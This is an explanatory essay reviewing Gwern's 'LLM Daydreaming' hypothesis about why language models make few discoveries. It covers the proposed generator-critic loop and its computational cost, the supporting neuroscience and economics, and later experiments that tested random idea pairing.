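# Gwern's "LLM Daydreaming" hypothesis on why language models make few discoveries

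## What question does the essay answer, and what does it say is missing?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. By 2025, such models held more facts than any person could, yet they seemed to have made no major discovery of their own. *LLM Daydreaming*, a 2025 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, proposed a reason. People's minds keep working when idle and occasionally find a valuable connection, but an LLM does nothing between requests. Gwern suggested a background process, the "day-dreaming loop", that would keep pairing stored ideas and save the interesting results, though it would require a lot of computation. The essay predates the AI discoveries of 2026.

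### Patel's question

Gwern was answering a question from Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who often interviews AI researchers. The question goes back to at least August 2023, when Patel put it to the head of the AI company Anthropic in the interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. Patel asked why the models, which had more or less all of human knowledge memorized, had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He said that a moderately intelligent person who had memorized that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and that this might point to a cure.

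Amodei agreed that there had been no big discoveries. He thought this was mainly because the models were not yet skilled enough, and that scaling would change that. He had no real answer to the odder part of the question, which was why their enormous advantage in knowledge had not already led to a discovery somewhere. He did expect biology to be a promising field, because discoveries there depend on knowing a great many things, and he thought the models were "just on the cusp" of putting those things together.

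Eighteen months later, the economist Alex Tabarrok returned to the question in *Dwarkesh's Question*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he writes with Tyler Cowen. He recalled his 2023 quip that the models probably had made such connections but nobody had asked them. By February 2025 he was less sure. Patel had told him that no good answers had come in.

The question assumes that published work contains useful connections nobody has noticed. This was true at least in the 1980s, when the information scientist Don Swanson found one in the medical literature. One group of papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and platelets less prone to clump. Another reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers go cold and white when small blood vessels constrict, tend to have viscous blood and sticky platelets. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other. In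 1986 Swanson combined the findings and proposed fish oil as a treatment. Three years later, a small controlled trial by DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah found that it delayed attacks in patients with the primary form of the condition, which has no underlying disease.

Swanson did the same for migraine and magnesium in 1988. Patel seems to have had this case in mind in *2027 Intelligence Explosion* in April 2025, when he spoke of "some guy" who noticed that magnesium deficiency resembles what happens in the brain during a migraine. Both examples are fair for Patel's purpose, because Swanson reached his hypotheses without a laboratory, by thinking to combine published facts that an LLM also has.

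### The two missing faculties

Gwern names two differences between LLMs and human researchers that might explain the gap.

The first is continual learning, which means updating a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) from experience after its main training. Developers normally freeze the weights of deployed LLMs, so nothing a model works out in one conversation changes them. The weights could be updated, and Gwern points to dynamic evaluation, an old technique that adjusts them as the model reads new text. He compares the lack of continual learning to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new lasting memories, and says he knows of no one with the condition who produced a major novelty. He allows that this lack "may be an adequate answer all on its own", because a system that cannot learn stays close to what it already knows, and ideas close to existing knowledge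 are rarely impressive.

The amnesia claim is weaker evidence than it sounds. Severe anterograde amnesia and major discoveries are both rare, so one would expect almost no major discoveries by people with this amnesia even if it did not harm creativity. Experiments are better evidence, and their results tend to support Gwern's view. Melissa Duff and colleagues reported in 2013 that patients with severe amnesia from damage to the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form memories, did worse than healthy people on standard creativity tests. This is some support for a link between memory and new ideas, but it falls far short of showing that frozen weights kept LLMs from making discoveries.

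The second missing faculty is continual thinking. Human researchers keep thinking when they are not working, and they learn from their own thoughts as well as from observation. Gwern's evidence comes partly from research, chiefly on the incubation effect (people often do better on a problem after setting it aside), and partly from everyday life. People think of a clever retort hours too late, suddenly remember the stove, or come up with a pun about buying kohl at Kohl's for no reason. He reports that the idea for the essay came to him this way while he was writing about the esthetics of video games.

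From such cases he infers that the underlying process is involuntary and unconscious, can draw on anything a person has learned, and is not exhausted over a lifetime. Intense concentration seems to suppress it; in his own experience, the stray thoughts stop during hard work and surge in the break afterwards. He also thinks it must run many attempts in parallel. The ideas it joins are so far apart that the brain could hardly have predicted a connection, so it must try a great many pairs for each useful one. He associates this process with the default mode network, a set of brain regions that become more active when a person has no outside task and that researchers connect with mind-wandering.

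The essay focuses on continual thinking. It gives continual learning only three short paragraphs, but the proposed loop includes a form of it, since the loop stores its good results and draws on them later. Gwern writes "I don't know" about where in the brain the process happens. He offers the loop as an example of what an answer might look like, one that fits his list of properties and is "not obviously wrong".

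### How well the brain analogy holds

The incubation effect is real but modest. Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, pooled the experiments then available and found a positive effect, larger for divergent thinking (coming up with many different ideas) than for insight puzzles. *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving* puts that effect at an average of 0.29 standard deviations over 117 studies. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity*, found an effect of 0.39 from 52 studies.

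It is less clear what happens during the break. Sio and Ormerod found that demanding tasks shrank the benefit, which agrees with Gwern's impression that concentration crowds out the process. But they also found that on verbal insight problems an easy task helped more than rest did, which doesn't fit well with a process that is supposed to run when the brain is otherwise unoccupied. Liu and colleagues found that the benefit did not depend on mental load. A break may also help without the brain working on anything. *Creativity*, a review of work on the unconscious side of incubation, mentions relaxation and forgetting whatever had misled the person.

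If daydreaming is what makes a break helpful, people whose minds wander more during the break should improve more. Baird and colleagues reported an early result like this, but several later teams failed to find it. Du, Gordon and Tolmie (2025), in *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation*, gave 85 people creativity tasks before and after about fifteen minutes of easy word-matching, which they interrupted occasionally to ask whether the person's mind had drifted. Mind-wandering had no significant effect on divergent thinking. On word puzzles with a single answer, drifting that people were aware of helped with easy items they had already seen, while drifting they were unaware of, the kind Gwern describes, went with worse results on new items of moderate difficulty. However, a preregistered study by McDaniel, Habibi and Kaplan (2025), *Mind wandering during creative incubation predicts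 increases in creative performance*, did find the link in a story-writing task. The evidence for sleep, which Gwern also discusses, is mixed at best. *Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks* found no benefit from sleep on either task.

Researchers can test the default mode network directly because surgeons sometimes put electrodes in the brains of awake patients. In *The default network is causally linked to creative thinking*, Shofty, Gonen and colleagues (2022) tested 13 patients during operations to remove brain tumours. Patients had a minute per object to name unusual uses for things like a pencil or a car tire. They did this first without stimulation, then with new objects while a small current disrupted one spot on the cortex. The team chose a spot inside the network for nine patients and outside it for four. Patients named fewer uses under stimulation,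 but the uses were no less original.

The planned comparison doesn't fully support the title. Stimulation reduced the number of ideas about as much outside the network as inside it. A difference appeared only after the team regrouped the patients by how closely the connections of the spot actually stimulated resembled the standard map of the network. The regrouping was reasonable, because brains shift during surgery and the current may have missed its planned target, but it was an after-the-fact analysis of 13 people.

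Two years later a team that again included Shofty got nearly the reverse result. In *Default mode network electrophysiological dynamics and causal role in creative thinking*, Bartoli, Devara and colleagues (2024) stimulated the network in nine epilepsy patients who already had electrodes implanted. Originality fell, and measures of how varied the answers were did not change. The drop was small, from a median of 0.97 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 2, and it disappeared when the current stopped. The two teams measured originality differently. The first used how rarely healthy people give the same answer, and the second used how far the answer's meaning lies from the object's. They also mostly stimulated different places. These differences may explain the conflict. The experiments make it fairly likely that the network contributes something to creative thinking, but they don't establish what.

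Neither experiment tested whether the network searches random pairs of memories. The patients had an object in front of them and were told to find uses for it, which is very different from idle recombination. In Bartoli and colleagues' second task, the closest to daydreaming, patients let their minds wander for twenty seconds and then described their thoughts. Stimulation had no measurable effect on this task. Network activity also rose more while patients were recounting their thoughts than while they were having them, which the team interprets as a sign that retrieving memories drives much of the activity.

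Some of the theory fits Gwern's hypothesis better. Shofty and colleagues describe a model in which the default network produces candidate ideas, a second network picks out the promising ones, and a third keeps the stream of ideas directed at a goal. Gwern's loop similarly proposes ideas and then filters them. But the model doesn't require the candidates to be random, and *The Eyes as a Mirror of the Unconscious* argues that hidden thinking during a break is a goal-oriented search. Gwern's own example isn't random either, since he has the brain reach the Kohl's pun by retrieving two "loosely semantic-net-related concepts". If retrieval already favours related ideas, the argument that the brain must be trying huge numbers of hopeless pairs is much weaker.

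Gwern's remarks on animals do not help much. He guesses that almost no animals have "eureka!" moments, which he connects with the resources the process takes. He also says there are few signs of a default mode network outside primates, except possibly in rats and some other mammals. Hanbing Lu and colleagues did describe such a network in rats in 2012, but few people would credit rats with eureka moments, so having the network cannot be enough to produce them. His guess about insight is also hard to check. Psychologists have argued for a century over whether Wolfgang Köhler's chimpanzees, which stacked boxes to reach fruit, had an insight or got there by trial and error.

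None of this refutes the proposal for LLMs, since a loop that pairs ideas at random might work in a computer even if no brain does this. But neuroscience gives the proposal little support, so the case for it has to rest on other evidence.

### Other answers from 2025

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thought the problem was what developers reward. In *The Einstein AI model*, he describes himself as a straight-A student who turned out to be a mediocre researcher because he struggled to question what he had been taught. He argues that LLMs are the same type of student. They do "manifold filling", filling in the gaps between things people already know, and the usual benchmarks encourage this by asking hard questions with known answers. Copernicus, by contrast, he says, had to go against everything in his training data. In June, Fortune (2025) reported Wolf making a similar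 point about Go, that mastering the rules is impressive but inventing such a game is the bigger challenge.

This is a good explanation of why LLMs might not produce a Copernicus. It is a less satisfying answer to Patel, because Swanson did not overturn anything. His fish oil hypothesis filled a gap in existing knowledge, and LLMs were not producing hypotheses of that kind either. Wolf's other example, the step from studying CRISPR as a bacterial immune system to using it to edit genes, fits Gwern's view better than Wolf's own, since it applies a known mechanism to a new use.

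In the April 2025 conversation with Patel, the blogger Scott Alexander questioned the premise, saying that people miss such links too. English speakers use "happy", "hapless" and "perhaps" all their lives without noticing the common root, though they find it plausible as soon as someone points it out. Patel objected that people do sometimes find such links. He cited David Anthony, who used shared words for wheels and horses across Indo-European languages to argue for a common ancestral people years before the genetic evidence arrived. Alexander replied that Anthony had thought about the subject for years and had good heuristics and some luck. He then imagined a program that compared every combination of words it knew and noted the similar ones on a scratch pad. This is similar to Gwern's loop, but Alexander expected the program to be overwhelmed by the number of combinations unless it had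 better heuristics for choosing among them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who took part in the same conversation, had a simpler explanation: nobody had trained the models to look for unnoticed connections. He said that predicting text gives them little incentive to do so, and that hardly anyone had seriously tried to build software around a model to make it search for them. Patel pointed out how valuable such training would be, and Kokotajlo replied that it would be very hard to set up. On his account, an LLM could have a background process and still be poor at using it.

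People also disputed whether the puzzle existed. Early in 2025 Cole Wyeth argued on the forum LessWrong that LLMs had not produced novel insights, and the AI researcher Abram Demski asked the forum's readers whether they had. One of the better candidates was an anecdote in which an LLM suggested a fix for a failing step in a chemist's synthesis. The fix worked, and a search found no earlier discussion of it. Months later Wyeth still found the examples weak. He thought that a mathematical result others had cited merely filled in a step the researchers could have done themselves, and that the chemistry fix might have been luck, since people retell the suggestions that work and forget the rest.

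The reply was that one real example is enough to show that LLMs can have insights, lucky or not, and that the useful question is how often they do so compared with human scientists. Gwern's hypothesis fits this question better than the original one. He grants that LLMs come tantalizingly close to insight when given the right hints, and a process that continually tries pairs of ideas is a way to do without those hints.

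## How would the daydreaming loop work, and what would it cost?

Gwern first presents the loop as a guess about the brain and then sketches it as a short program for an LLM. The program repeatedly draws two passages at random from a store of text. A generator model looks for a link between them, and a critic, which can be a second model or the same one with a different prompt, scores the result. If the score is high enough, the program saves the result to the store, where later draws can include it.

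### One pair through the loop

Suppose the store holds the medical literature as of 1985, split into passages, and the program happens to draw one passage on what fish oil does to blood and another on the blood of Raynaud's patients. These are the two halves of Swanson's fish oil discovery.

The generator receives both passages with a prompt in which Gwern calls the model "a creative synthesizer" and tells it to find deep, non-obvious connections, to speculate, and to ground its reasoning. He lists five things to try: an abstract analogy, a metaphor, a similar problem or solution in different fields, a combination that makes something new or solves a problem, and a revealing contradiction. In this example, the fourth would be enough for the generator to propose that fish oil might relieve Raynaud's syndrome.

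The critic then scores this hypothesis from 1 to 10 for novelty (where 10 is "paradigm-shifting"), coherence and usefulness, and adds a brief justification. Suppose the scores are 7, 9 and 9. The program saves the hypothesis and later draws it alongside a passage about measuring blood flow in the fingers. The generator may then propose a clinical trial.

Most draws would look nothing like this. If the program pairs fish oil with medieval tax records, the generator will still write something, because it has been prompted to, and the critic has to reject it.

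Gwern doesn't specify the passing score or how to combine the three scores. The method of combining them matters because an average could let through an idea that scores 10 for novelty and 9 for usefulness but 2 for coherence, such as a perpetual motion machine. In *Combinatorial Creativity*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2025) multiply novelty by utility, so a useless idea scores zero however novel it is. They trained small language models to find paths through an artificial network of concepts, and the paths became less novel as they had to meet more conditions to count as useful. If scientific ideas behave the same way, few will score well on all three measures. They suggest that frontier models share the problem, but this is a long extrapolation because their largest model had 100 million parameters.

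The critic's prompt contains the hypothesis but not the two source passages or any results from a literature search. The critic can therefore judge novelty only from what the model learned in training, and could mistake an idea already published in an obscure journal for a new one.

### Variants, and a warning

Random sampling produces repeats, so a program that makes as many draws as there are pairs will cover only about 63% of them. Gwern mentions several refinements, including sampling without replacement, which avoids repeats, and importance sampling, which draws the more promising pairs more often. He doubts that such methods can save very much, because the most far-flung pairs may be the valuable ones. A pair that was once uninteresting may also become interesting after the thinker learns something else, so rechecking it can be worthwhile. For an LLM, this applies only if someone updates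 the model or gives it new material.

In another variant, developers could train the model on both good and bad results, each with a label, and then prompt it with the "interesting" label. The model would then also learn from the failures, which make up the vast majority of results. But it would learn the critic's idea of what is interesting, which may be wrong.

The critic will sometimes rate bad ideas highly, and the search will save them along with the good ones. Training the generator on the saved ideas then makes it produce more of the bad ones. Gwern's remark that the search is "dangerously self-adversarial" refers to this risk. He raises it as a question, asking whether outside "oracles" should review results before the program saves them.

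*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2025) analyses a simple version of this mathematically. A model draws k answers to a question, and a judge picks among them, favouring the ones it scores highest. When the judge's scoring rule is close to the truth, the expected error keeps falling as k grows. When the rule is far off, the error falls at first, but beyond some k, drawing more answers increases it. In tests with small language models on school mathematics problems, Halder and Pehlevan also found that results were best at a finite number of samples.

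Gwern's loop saves every idea that scores above a cutoff, not just the top scorer. If the generator and critic stayed fixed, the share of bad ideas among those saved would stay the same however long the loop ran. That share could rise once saved ideas go back into the store or into training, but this feedback is supposed to make the loop powerful.

### What a pass costs, and what comes out of it

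The essay contains no cost calculation, so these figures are only an illustration. A store of N items has N(N−1)/2 pairs, so a thousand items make about 500,000 pairs and a million make about 500 billion. If generating and scoring one idea costs a tenth of a cent, going through every pair once costs about $500 for the small store and about $500 million for the large one.

The loop can draw pairs at random rather than test every one. If 1 pair in 100,000 is valuable, it will find one for every $100 spent, on average, which seems cheap for a scientific discovery.

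The difficulty is recognising the valuable idea. Suppose a very good critic passes 99% of valuable ideas and only 1% of worthless ones. Out of 100,000 pairs, it will almost certainly pass the one valuable idea, along with about 1,000 of the 99,999 worthless ones. **Only about 1 in 1,000 of the ideas that pass is valuable.** If an expert needs five minutes per idea, checking them all takes about 84 hours, or two working weeks. The expert's time would cost far more than the $100 of computation, and five minutes is optimistic for a medical hypothesis.

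More critics would help if they erred independently. A second critic with the same error rates would raise the share of good ideas to about 1 in 11, and a third would raise it to about 9 in 10. The second critic would add little cost because it only has to read the 1% of ideas that the first one passes. But independence is hard to get. If one LLM wrongly passes an idea because it resembles the good ideas in the training data, a similar LLM will probably pass it too, and asking the same one three times may achieve very little. Gwern mentions outside reviewers only in passing, but they deserve more attention for this reason.

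Choosing better pairs would also help. If 1 in 1,000 of the pairs chosen were valuable, about 1 in 11 of those a single critic accepted would again be valuable. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2018) presents an economic model of this possibility, in which AI predicts which combinations have the highest potential. This is a rather different proposal from daydreaming, because the choice of pairs becomes less random as the predictions become more accurate.

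Gwern expects the critic to work because he thinks recognising a good answer is easier than producing one, a difference known as the generator–verifier gap. His example is that laughing at a pun is easier than making one. The gap exists for some tasks. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models checked their own solutions to hard mathematics problems and judged steps correctly more often than they had written correct steps.

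For other tasks the gap can shrink or reverse. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that finding an answer is generally harder than checking it when a question has only one right answer, but when there are many, producing one may be easier than judging whether a borderline answer is right. In the experiments of *The Future of Facts* (2026), the gap appeared for facts only within a certain range of exposure to them in training.

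"Find an interesting connection between these two things" is such an open question that almost any fluent paragraph is some kind of answer, and the hard part is telling which answers are worth having. People can test a pun by whether it makes them laugh, but a hypothesis can be much harder to test. Swanson's fish oil hypothesis took a minute to read, but it took a clinical trial to find out whether it was right. So the gap is probably real for puns and proofs, but much less dependable for the discoveries Patel asked about.

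### Can the loop run out of ideas?

Gwern thinks not, because each saved result can combine with everything already in the store. He cites a supporting model from the economist Charles I. Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2021).

Jones treats an idea as a recipe made from existing ingredients. Each recipe's value is an independent random draw, and the economy uses only the best recipe anyone has found. Most recipes are worthless, and the economist George Akerlof reportedly compared them to "chicken ice cream".

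Suppose the chance that a recipe is worth more than x is e^(−θx), where θ sets how quickly good recipes become rare. This is an exponential tail. After K draws, the chance that the next recipe beats the record is about 1/K. Setting e^(−θZ) equal to 1/K gives the typical size of the record:

Z ≈ (log K)/θ

This growth is slow because each tenfold increase in the number of recipes improves the best one by the same amount, whether the total goes from ten to a hundred or from a billion to ten billion.

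Charles Jones avoids this problem by making K enormous. If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are K = 2^N recipes, and log K is N log 2. The best recipe then improves in proportion to the number of ingredients. If the number of ingredients grows by a steady percentage each year, so does the value of the best recipe, even though the easy discoveries are made first.

But the result Gwern cites does not apply to a loop that tries each pair in a fixed store. The daydreaming loop draws pairs, and N ingredients form only about N²/2 of them, so log K is about 2 log N. Going from 100 ingredients to a million raises log K from 8.5 to 27, which makes the best pair about three times as good. For subsets, the same increase makes the best recipe ten thousand times as good.

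Gwern argues that the loop doesn't need to sample combinations of three or more ideas directly, because feedback lets it save A with B and later combine the result with C. This requires only that one of the three possible pairs be interesting enough to save. It works well for Charles Jones's example of the printing press, since ink and movable type are already useful together as a stamp. It fails for a safe that needs three keys, where no two keys do anything. Gwern guesses that such cases are too rare to matter.

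Feeding stored pairs back into the loop can in principle reach any combination of ideas, but in practice it explores only those that build on a pair that passed the filter. With 100 ideas and a 1% chance that any pair passes, about 49 pairs enter the store, and each can combine with 98 other ideas. That covers around 4,800 of the 161,700 possible triples, or 3%.

It might still be enough. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) explained the Industrial Revolution using a model of recombination with feedback, in which a sudden takeoff follows a very long period of slow change with probability one. A loop that tests each pair only once isn't guaranteed to take off. If it starts with N₀ items and a fraction p of all pairs is valuable, it eventually stops producing new items when N₀ is less than about 1/(2p). At a 1% success rate, a store of 40 items stops growing at about 55, while a store of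 100 grows without limit. At 1 in 100,000, the threshold is about 50,000 items.

A million items is comfortably above that. Assuming a perfect critic, a constant success rate and the same tenth of a cent per pair, the first three passes would look like this:

| Pass | Items in the store | New pairs to test | Cost | Valuable ideas added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 500 billion | $500 million | 5 million |
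| 2 | 6 million | 17.5 trillion | $17.5 billion | 175 million |
| 3 | 181 million | 16,400 trillion | $16 trillion | 164 billion |

In theory, then, feedback closes the difference. Each pass adds roughly twice as much to log K as the one before, the kind of growth Charles Jones gets from subsets. But the third pass costs about half the annual output of the United States.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an explainer on the economics of recombination, makes the same point with an example that starts with 100 ideas and assumes that 1% of combinations succeed. The first two rounds add 49 and then 61 new ideas, and growth looks unremarkable until the sixth round, when there are 153 million candidates to test. At $1 million per test, the entire US GDP of 2020 would have paid for only 21 million tests. From then on, growth is limited by the testing budget rather than the supply of combinations.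 Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, had already concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is less our ability to generate ideas than our ability to process them into usable form.

If the budget grows by a steady percentage each year, K grows exponentially and log K grows linearly, so the best idea improves by the same amount every year. That amount is a smaller percentage improvement each year.

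Charles Jones considers whether researchers could evaluate so many recipes. He suggests that they can quickly discard chicken ice cream, as chess grandmasters ignore most legal moves, and quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote that "sterile combinations" never enter the inventor's mind. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that steady growth in this model depends on sorting through the possibilities at no cost. Running Gwern's loop costs money for every combination it generates and scores, including the sterile ones, so he cannot claim the model's growth rate for the expensive search he describes.

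An imperfect critic makes matters much worse. If the critic passes 1% of worthless ideas, as in the earlier example, the store would hold about 5 billion items after one full pass, of which only 6 million would be sound. The chance of drawing two sound items would then be about 1 in 700,000. Even a very good critic would therefore let enough worthless ideas into the store to ruin the loop before combinatorial growth could help.

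The argument could still hold if the values of ideas follow a Pareto distribution, where extremely good ideas are much less rare. The record would then grow as a power of K, and pairs alone would be enough for steady percentage growth. Charles Jones thinks the evidence favours thin tails, because the number of patents and papers has risen rapidly without a matching rise in economic growth, but nobody knows what the tail looks like for ideas from an LLM. Jones also assumes that recipes sharing ingredients have unrelated values. But in the loop, a thousand variations on one saved idea will often succeed or fail together, so they count for fewer than a thousand draws.

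### The daydreaming tax

Gwern calls the extra computation the "daydreaming tax". He puts it at less than 20:1, "based on the human example, as an upper bound", but doesn't show how he got that figure.

One can reconstruct a ratio of about 20:1 from how people spend their time. Gwern notes that hard thinking adds little to the brain's energy use, so the energy ratio of background to focused thinking is roughly the ratio of time spent on each. Someone who concentrates on a problem for about 70 minutes a day has about twenty times as long for everything else, including sleep. This is a guess about his reasoning, and it counts all the remaining time as daydreaming, so the ratio would be an upper bound, and only for brains. An LLM that draws pairs of concepts at random could need far more attempts per useful idea than a brain that retrieves related memories.

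In the same passage he says that adding such a process to an LLM might make each task "2 OOMs more expensive", or 100 times (two orders of magnitude). That is five times his upper bound. He may be including other costs, such as checking the results, but he doesn't list any. A little later he again writes of users paying 20 times more.

Under the earlier assumptions, a single user would get little from either tax. For a task that costs ten cents, a 20:1 tax adds $2, which pays for 2,000 pairs and a 2% chance of finding one valuable idea. A hundredfold tax raises that chance to about 10%. The user would also receive worthless ideas that the critic failed to reject, about 20 at the lower tax and 100 at the higher one. Gwern expects few users to pay for this, so his commercial predictions depend heavily on who would pay.

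The tax may be easier to bear if many users share it. Developers could use the extra compute in advance, by running the loop and training a model on the results, or at the time of use, by having the model daydream about the problem at hand. Gwern cites a second paper from 2021 by a different Jones, the AI researcher Andy Jones, who used a board game to measure how well one kind of compute substitutes for the other.

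In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones (2021) trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, on the board game Hex. AlphaZero searches ahead before each move, so either more training or more search can improve its play. On the 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training let the program play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search, until it was barely searching at all.

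Andy Jones had expected that improving play would take much less computation during a game than during training. He explains the result by noting that search during play only has to improve one decision, while training has to improve decisions across every position that might arise. But the benefits of training last. If the Hex ratio held for LLMs, spending ten times as much on training would pay for itself once the total cost of use exceeded about ten times the original training bill, which a popular model could reach but a specialised research tool probably would not.

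The Hex results support Gwern's claim that the extra computation can move from use to training, but not his claim that daydreaming is worth that computation. A Hex program searches for a good move in a given position, and the rules determine who has won. Daydreaming about random pairs of facts has no given problem to solve and no rules that determine whether the result is good.

In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied the related choice of which model a developer should train if users will sample many answers from it. They fitted their formulas to 106 models with up to 901 million parameters. For a fixed budget, it was best to train a much smaller model on much more text than the standard rules recommend, because a small model can make more attempts for the same money. That would suit a daydreaming loop, which needs an enormous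 number of cheap attempts. But they count a set of k attempts as a success if at least one is correct, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^k when each attempt succeeds with probability p. This formula leaves out the cost of identifying the correct attempt.

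## What has happened when people have tested the loop or its parts?

The software engineer Sean Goedecke had already been trying to build something similar when Gwern's essay appeared. He describes the prototype in *Practical notes on getting LLMs to generate new ideas*. He tried it with o3, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which were all current in mid-2025.

When he gave a model two random ideas and asked for connections, it readily found some, but they were vague. For fungal networks and touch screens, it might suggest interfaces that "leverage the networked nature of mycelium", with no workable description of one. The results improved when he used only ideas that describe a mechanism and gave the system a specific problem to think about. He chose a problem he knew well, which also made the ideas easier for him to judge. With his first version, he often couldn't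 tell whether the ideas were any good. But giving the system a problem made it less like daydreaming, which starts without one.

Goedecke also had trouble getting random facts out of the models. They kept giving him the same few, so he asked Claude Opus for twenty facts about one discipline after another and combined the lists. A program that draws passages from a store of text avoids this problem because it can select them with an ordinary random number generator. In another experiment, he filled the prompt with scraps of poetry and prose to imitate a person half-thinking about several things, but the models answered as if the scraps weren't there.

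The prototype did produce "a few genuinely novel ideas" that he thought promising, and he would pay for a version about 30% better. He doesn't report how many bad ideas came with them, or what the same models suggested when he simply asked them about the problem, so it is hard to say how much the pairing contributed.

A developer known as zby tested whether LLMs could reinvent Gwern's idea. The project, *DayDreaming Dagster Pipeline*, used DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both came out before Gwern's essay. The model receives a set of concepts, writes a draft and turns it into an essay, which LLMs including Claude Sonnet 4 then score. According to zby, the best essays independently described the loop, including the generator, the critic and the step that feeds good results back in.

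This shows that the models could assemble the idea from suitable parts. But zby chose the parts knowing what the models were supposed to find, and choosing them was most of the task. It is like handing someone the papers on fish oil and on Raynaud's syndrome and asking what they have in common. The project also publishes only the five top-scoring essays, so readers can't calculate a success rate or tell whether those five came from ten attempts or ten thousand.

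### Do random pairs help?

Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) tested random pairing on a larger scale in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*. They asked 140 people and seven LLMs to invent features for ten everyday products, such as a backpack or a car. Half of the ideas had to borrow a property from a randomly assigned source, such as a cactus or a symphony orchestra, while the other half started from an unmet user need. o3 rewrote all 2,800 ideas in a uniform style so that raters couldn't tell who had written them. About ten people then rated each idea on 5-point scales.

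Random sources raised the average originality of people's ideas from 2.57 to 2.93. The LLMs' ideas were more original to begin with, and random sources didn't improve them overall and may have made them slightly worse.

For o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, the two highest-rated models, random sources made no measurable difference across all pairings combined, but they raised originality by 0.12 points in the more distant half of the pairings and by 0.24 in the most distant tenth. Liu and colleagues suggest that LLMs were trained on so much text that they already reach moderately distant ideas on their own, so only a very remote source leads them to new ones.

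This somewhat supports Gwern's view that the most distant pairs may be the valuable ones. But the gains are small, and the most distant tenth contains only about 20 ideas from these two models. The team also singled out these models for their high ratings in the same experiment, which could exaggerate the benefit.

A highly original idea can also be far from a discovery. One of the most original human ideas, inspired by a pickle, was a green desk that smells of vinegar and releases juice when squeezed, which scored 4.78 for originality and 1.22 for usefulness. The LLMs made better use of their sources. People tended to copy how a pickle looks, while an LLM proposed car paint with tiny capsules of brine that seal scratches. This is closer to the deep connection that Gwern's prompt is meant to elicit, although nobody has checked whether such paint would work.

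If distance helps but most distant pairs are useless, one could search for combinations that are unusual but still make sense. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues tried this in *Alien Science* (2026), reducing 7,339 machine-learning papers to about 2,500 recurring ideas. They trained one small model on which ideas occur together in papers and another on which occur together in a single researcher's work. They looked for sets of three ideas that the first model rated as likely and the second as unlikely. These should be plausible projects that few researchers have the background to think of.

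They compared the new method's sets of three ideas with random sets and with sets chosen by Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro. The random sets led to ideas furthest from existing work, but on average they shared only 1.01 of their three ideas with the most similar real paper, where 1 is the minimum, so almost nothing suggested that the ideas belonged together. The new method's sets shared 1.66. The two LLMs kept choosing from the same narrow group of popular ideas, much as Goedecke's models kept returning the same facts. This is a good reason not to let the generator choose its own pairs.

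The score of 1.66 is less impressive than it looks, because the method used real papers to learn which ideas go together and the test measured how well its sets matched real papers. Artiles and colleagues leave human evaluation to future work, so it is unclear whether any of the combinations is worth pursuing.

### Running a whole loop

In *Interrupting the Loop*, Ono Filho (2026) built a more elaborate system, inspired by the theory of brain networks that best fits Gwern's hypothesis. It gives a single opening sentence to a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, and makes the model keep writing for 4,500 tokens (words or parts of words) without a task. One component monitors the text for promising moments, an LLM judge decides which passages deserve more attention, and the system can return to earlier material. Ono Filho then tested the system's parts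 under 24 conditions. Most tests used Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a small model by late-2026 standards, and Claude Opus 5 rated the text from 0 to 10.

Left alone, the base model soon got stuck, in one case repeating "Highly recommended" for two thousand tokens. Its average score for surprise was 0.45. Penalising repeated words raised this to 1.60. Inserting a sentence every 150 tokens to change the subject, such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name,", raised it to 3.02. The full system, with all its brain-inspired components, scored 2.70, so inserting stock sentences at fixed intervals did at least as well.

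Memory didn't help either. With an interruption every 300 tokens, the model scored 2.90 when it could see everything it had written and 3.75 when it kept only the opening sentence and the new one. The judge in the original system approved none of the 80 passages it reviewed, so it had no effect. Ono Filho then built a version in which Claude Opus 5 could cancel an interruption to let a good passage continue. It cancelled 40 of 300, but the writing didn't improve. The surprising passages also didn't develop into good texts. When Opus 5 rated the texts as wholes, no condition averaged above 2.5 for development, coherence, surprise or the way later parts built on earlier ones.

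Ono Filho also found that some of the apparent benefit came from repetition. He reused the same four sentences to change the subject, and the model often repeated what it had written after the same sentence last time. The judge received only the previous 600 tokens, so it frequently rated old text as a clever new connection. Without the copied passages, the gain in surprise from interruptions fell only from 1.42 to 1.19, but the gain in connection fell from 2.37 to 0.71. Gwern's critic, which doesn't receive the store either, could make the same mistake.

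Ono Filho then tried the method on bin packing, a problem with a clear measure of success, in which items arrive one at a time and must be fitted into as few bins as possible. The model wrote short programs for choosing a bin, and every 300 tokens he inserted a suggestion to try a particular new angle. The suggestions raised the number of working programs per run from 2.0 to 9.2, and the number of distinct ones from 1.8 to 5.1, but the best program was no better than without them. Clearing the earlier text at each interruption improved the best program slightly, usually to about the level of a textbook method. He did not feed the better programs back to the model for further improvement, so the experiment tested variation without selection.

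These results are evidence against the theory that copying the brain's division of labour makes a language model creative. They are weaker evidence about Gwern's loop, because the system didn't pair facts from a store, and small base models continuing stories are very different from a strong model reading medical papers.

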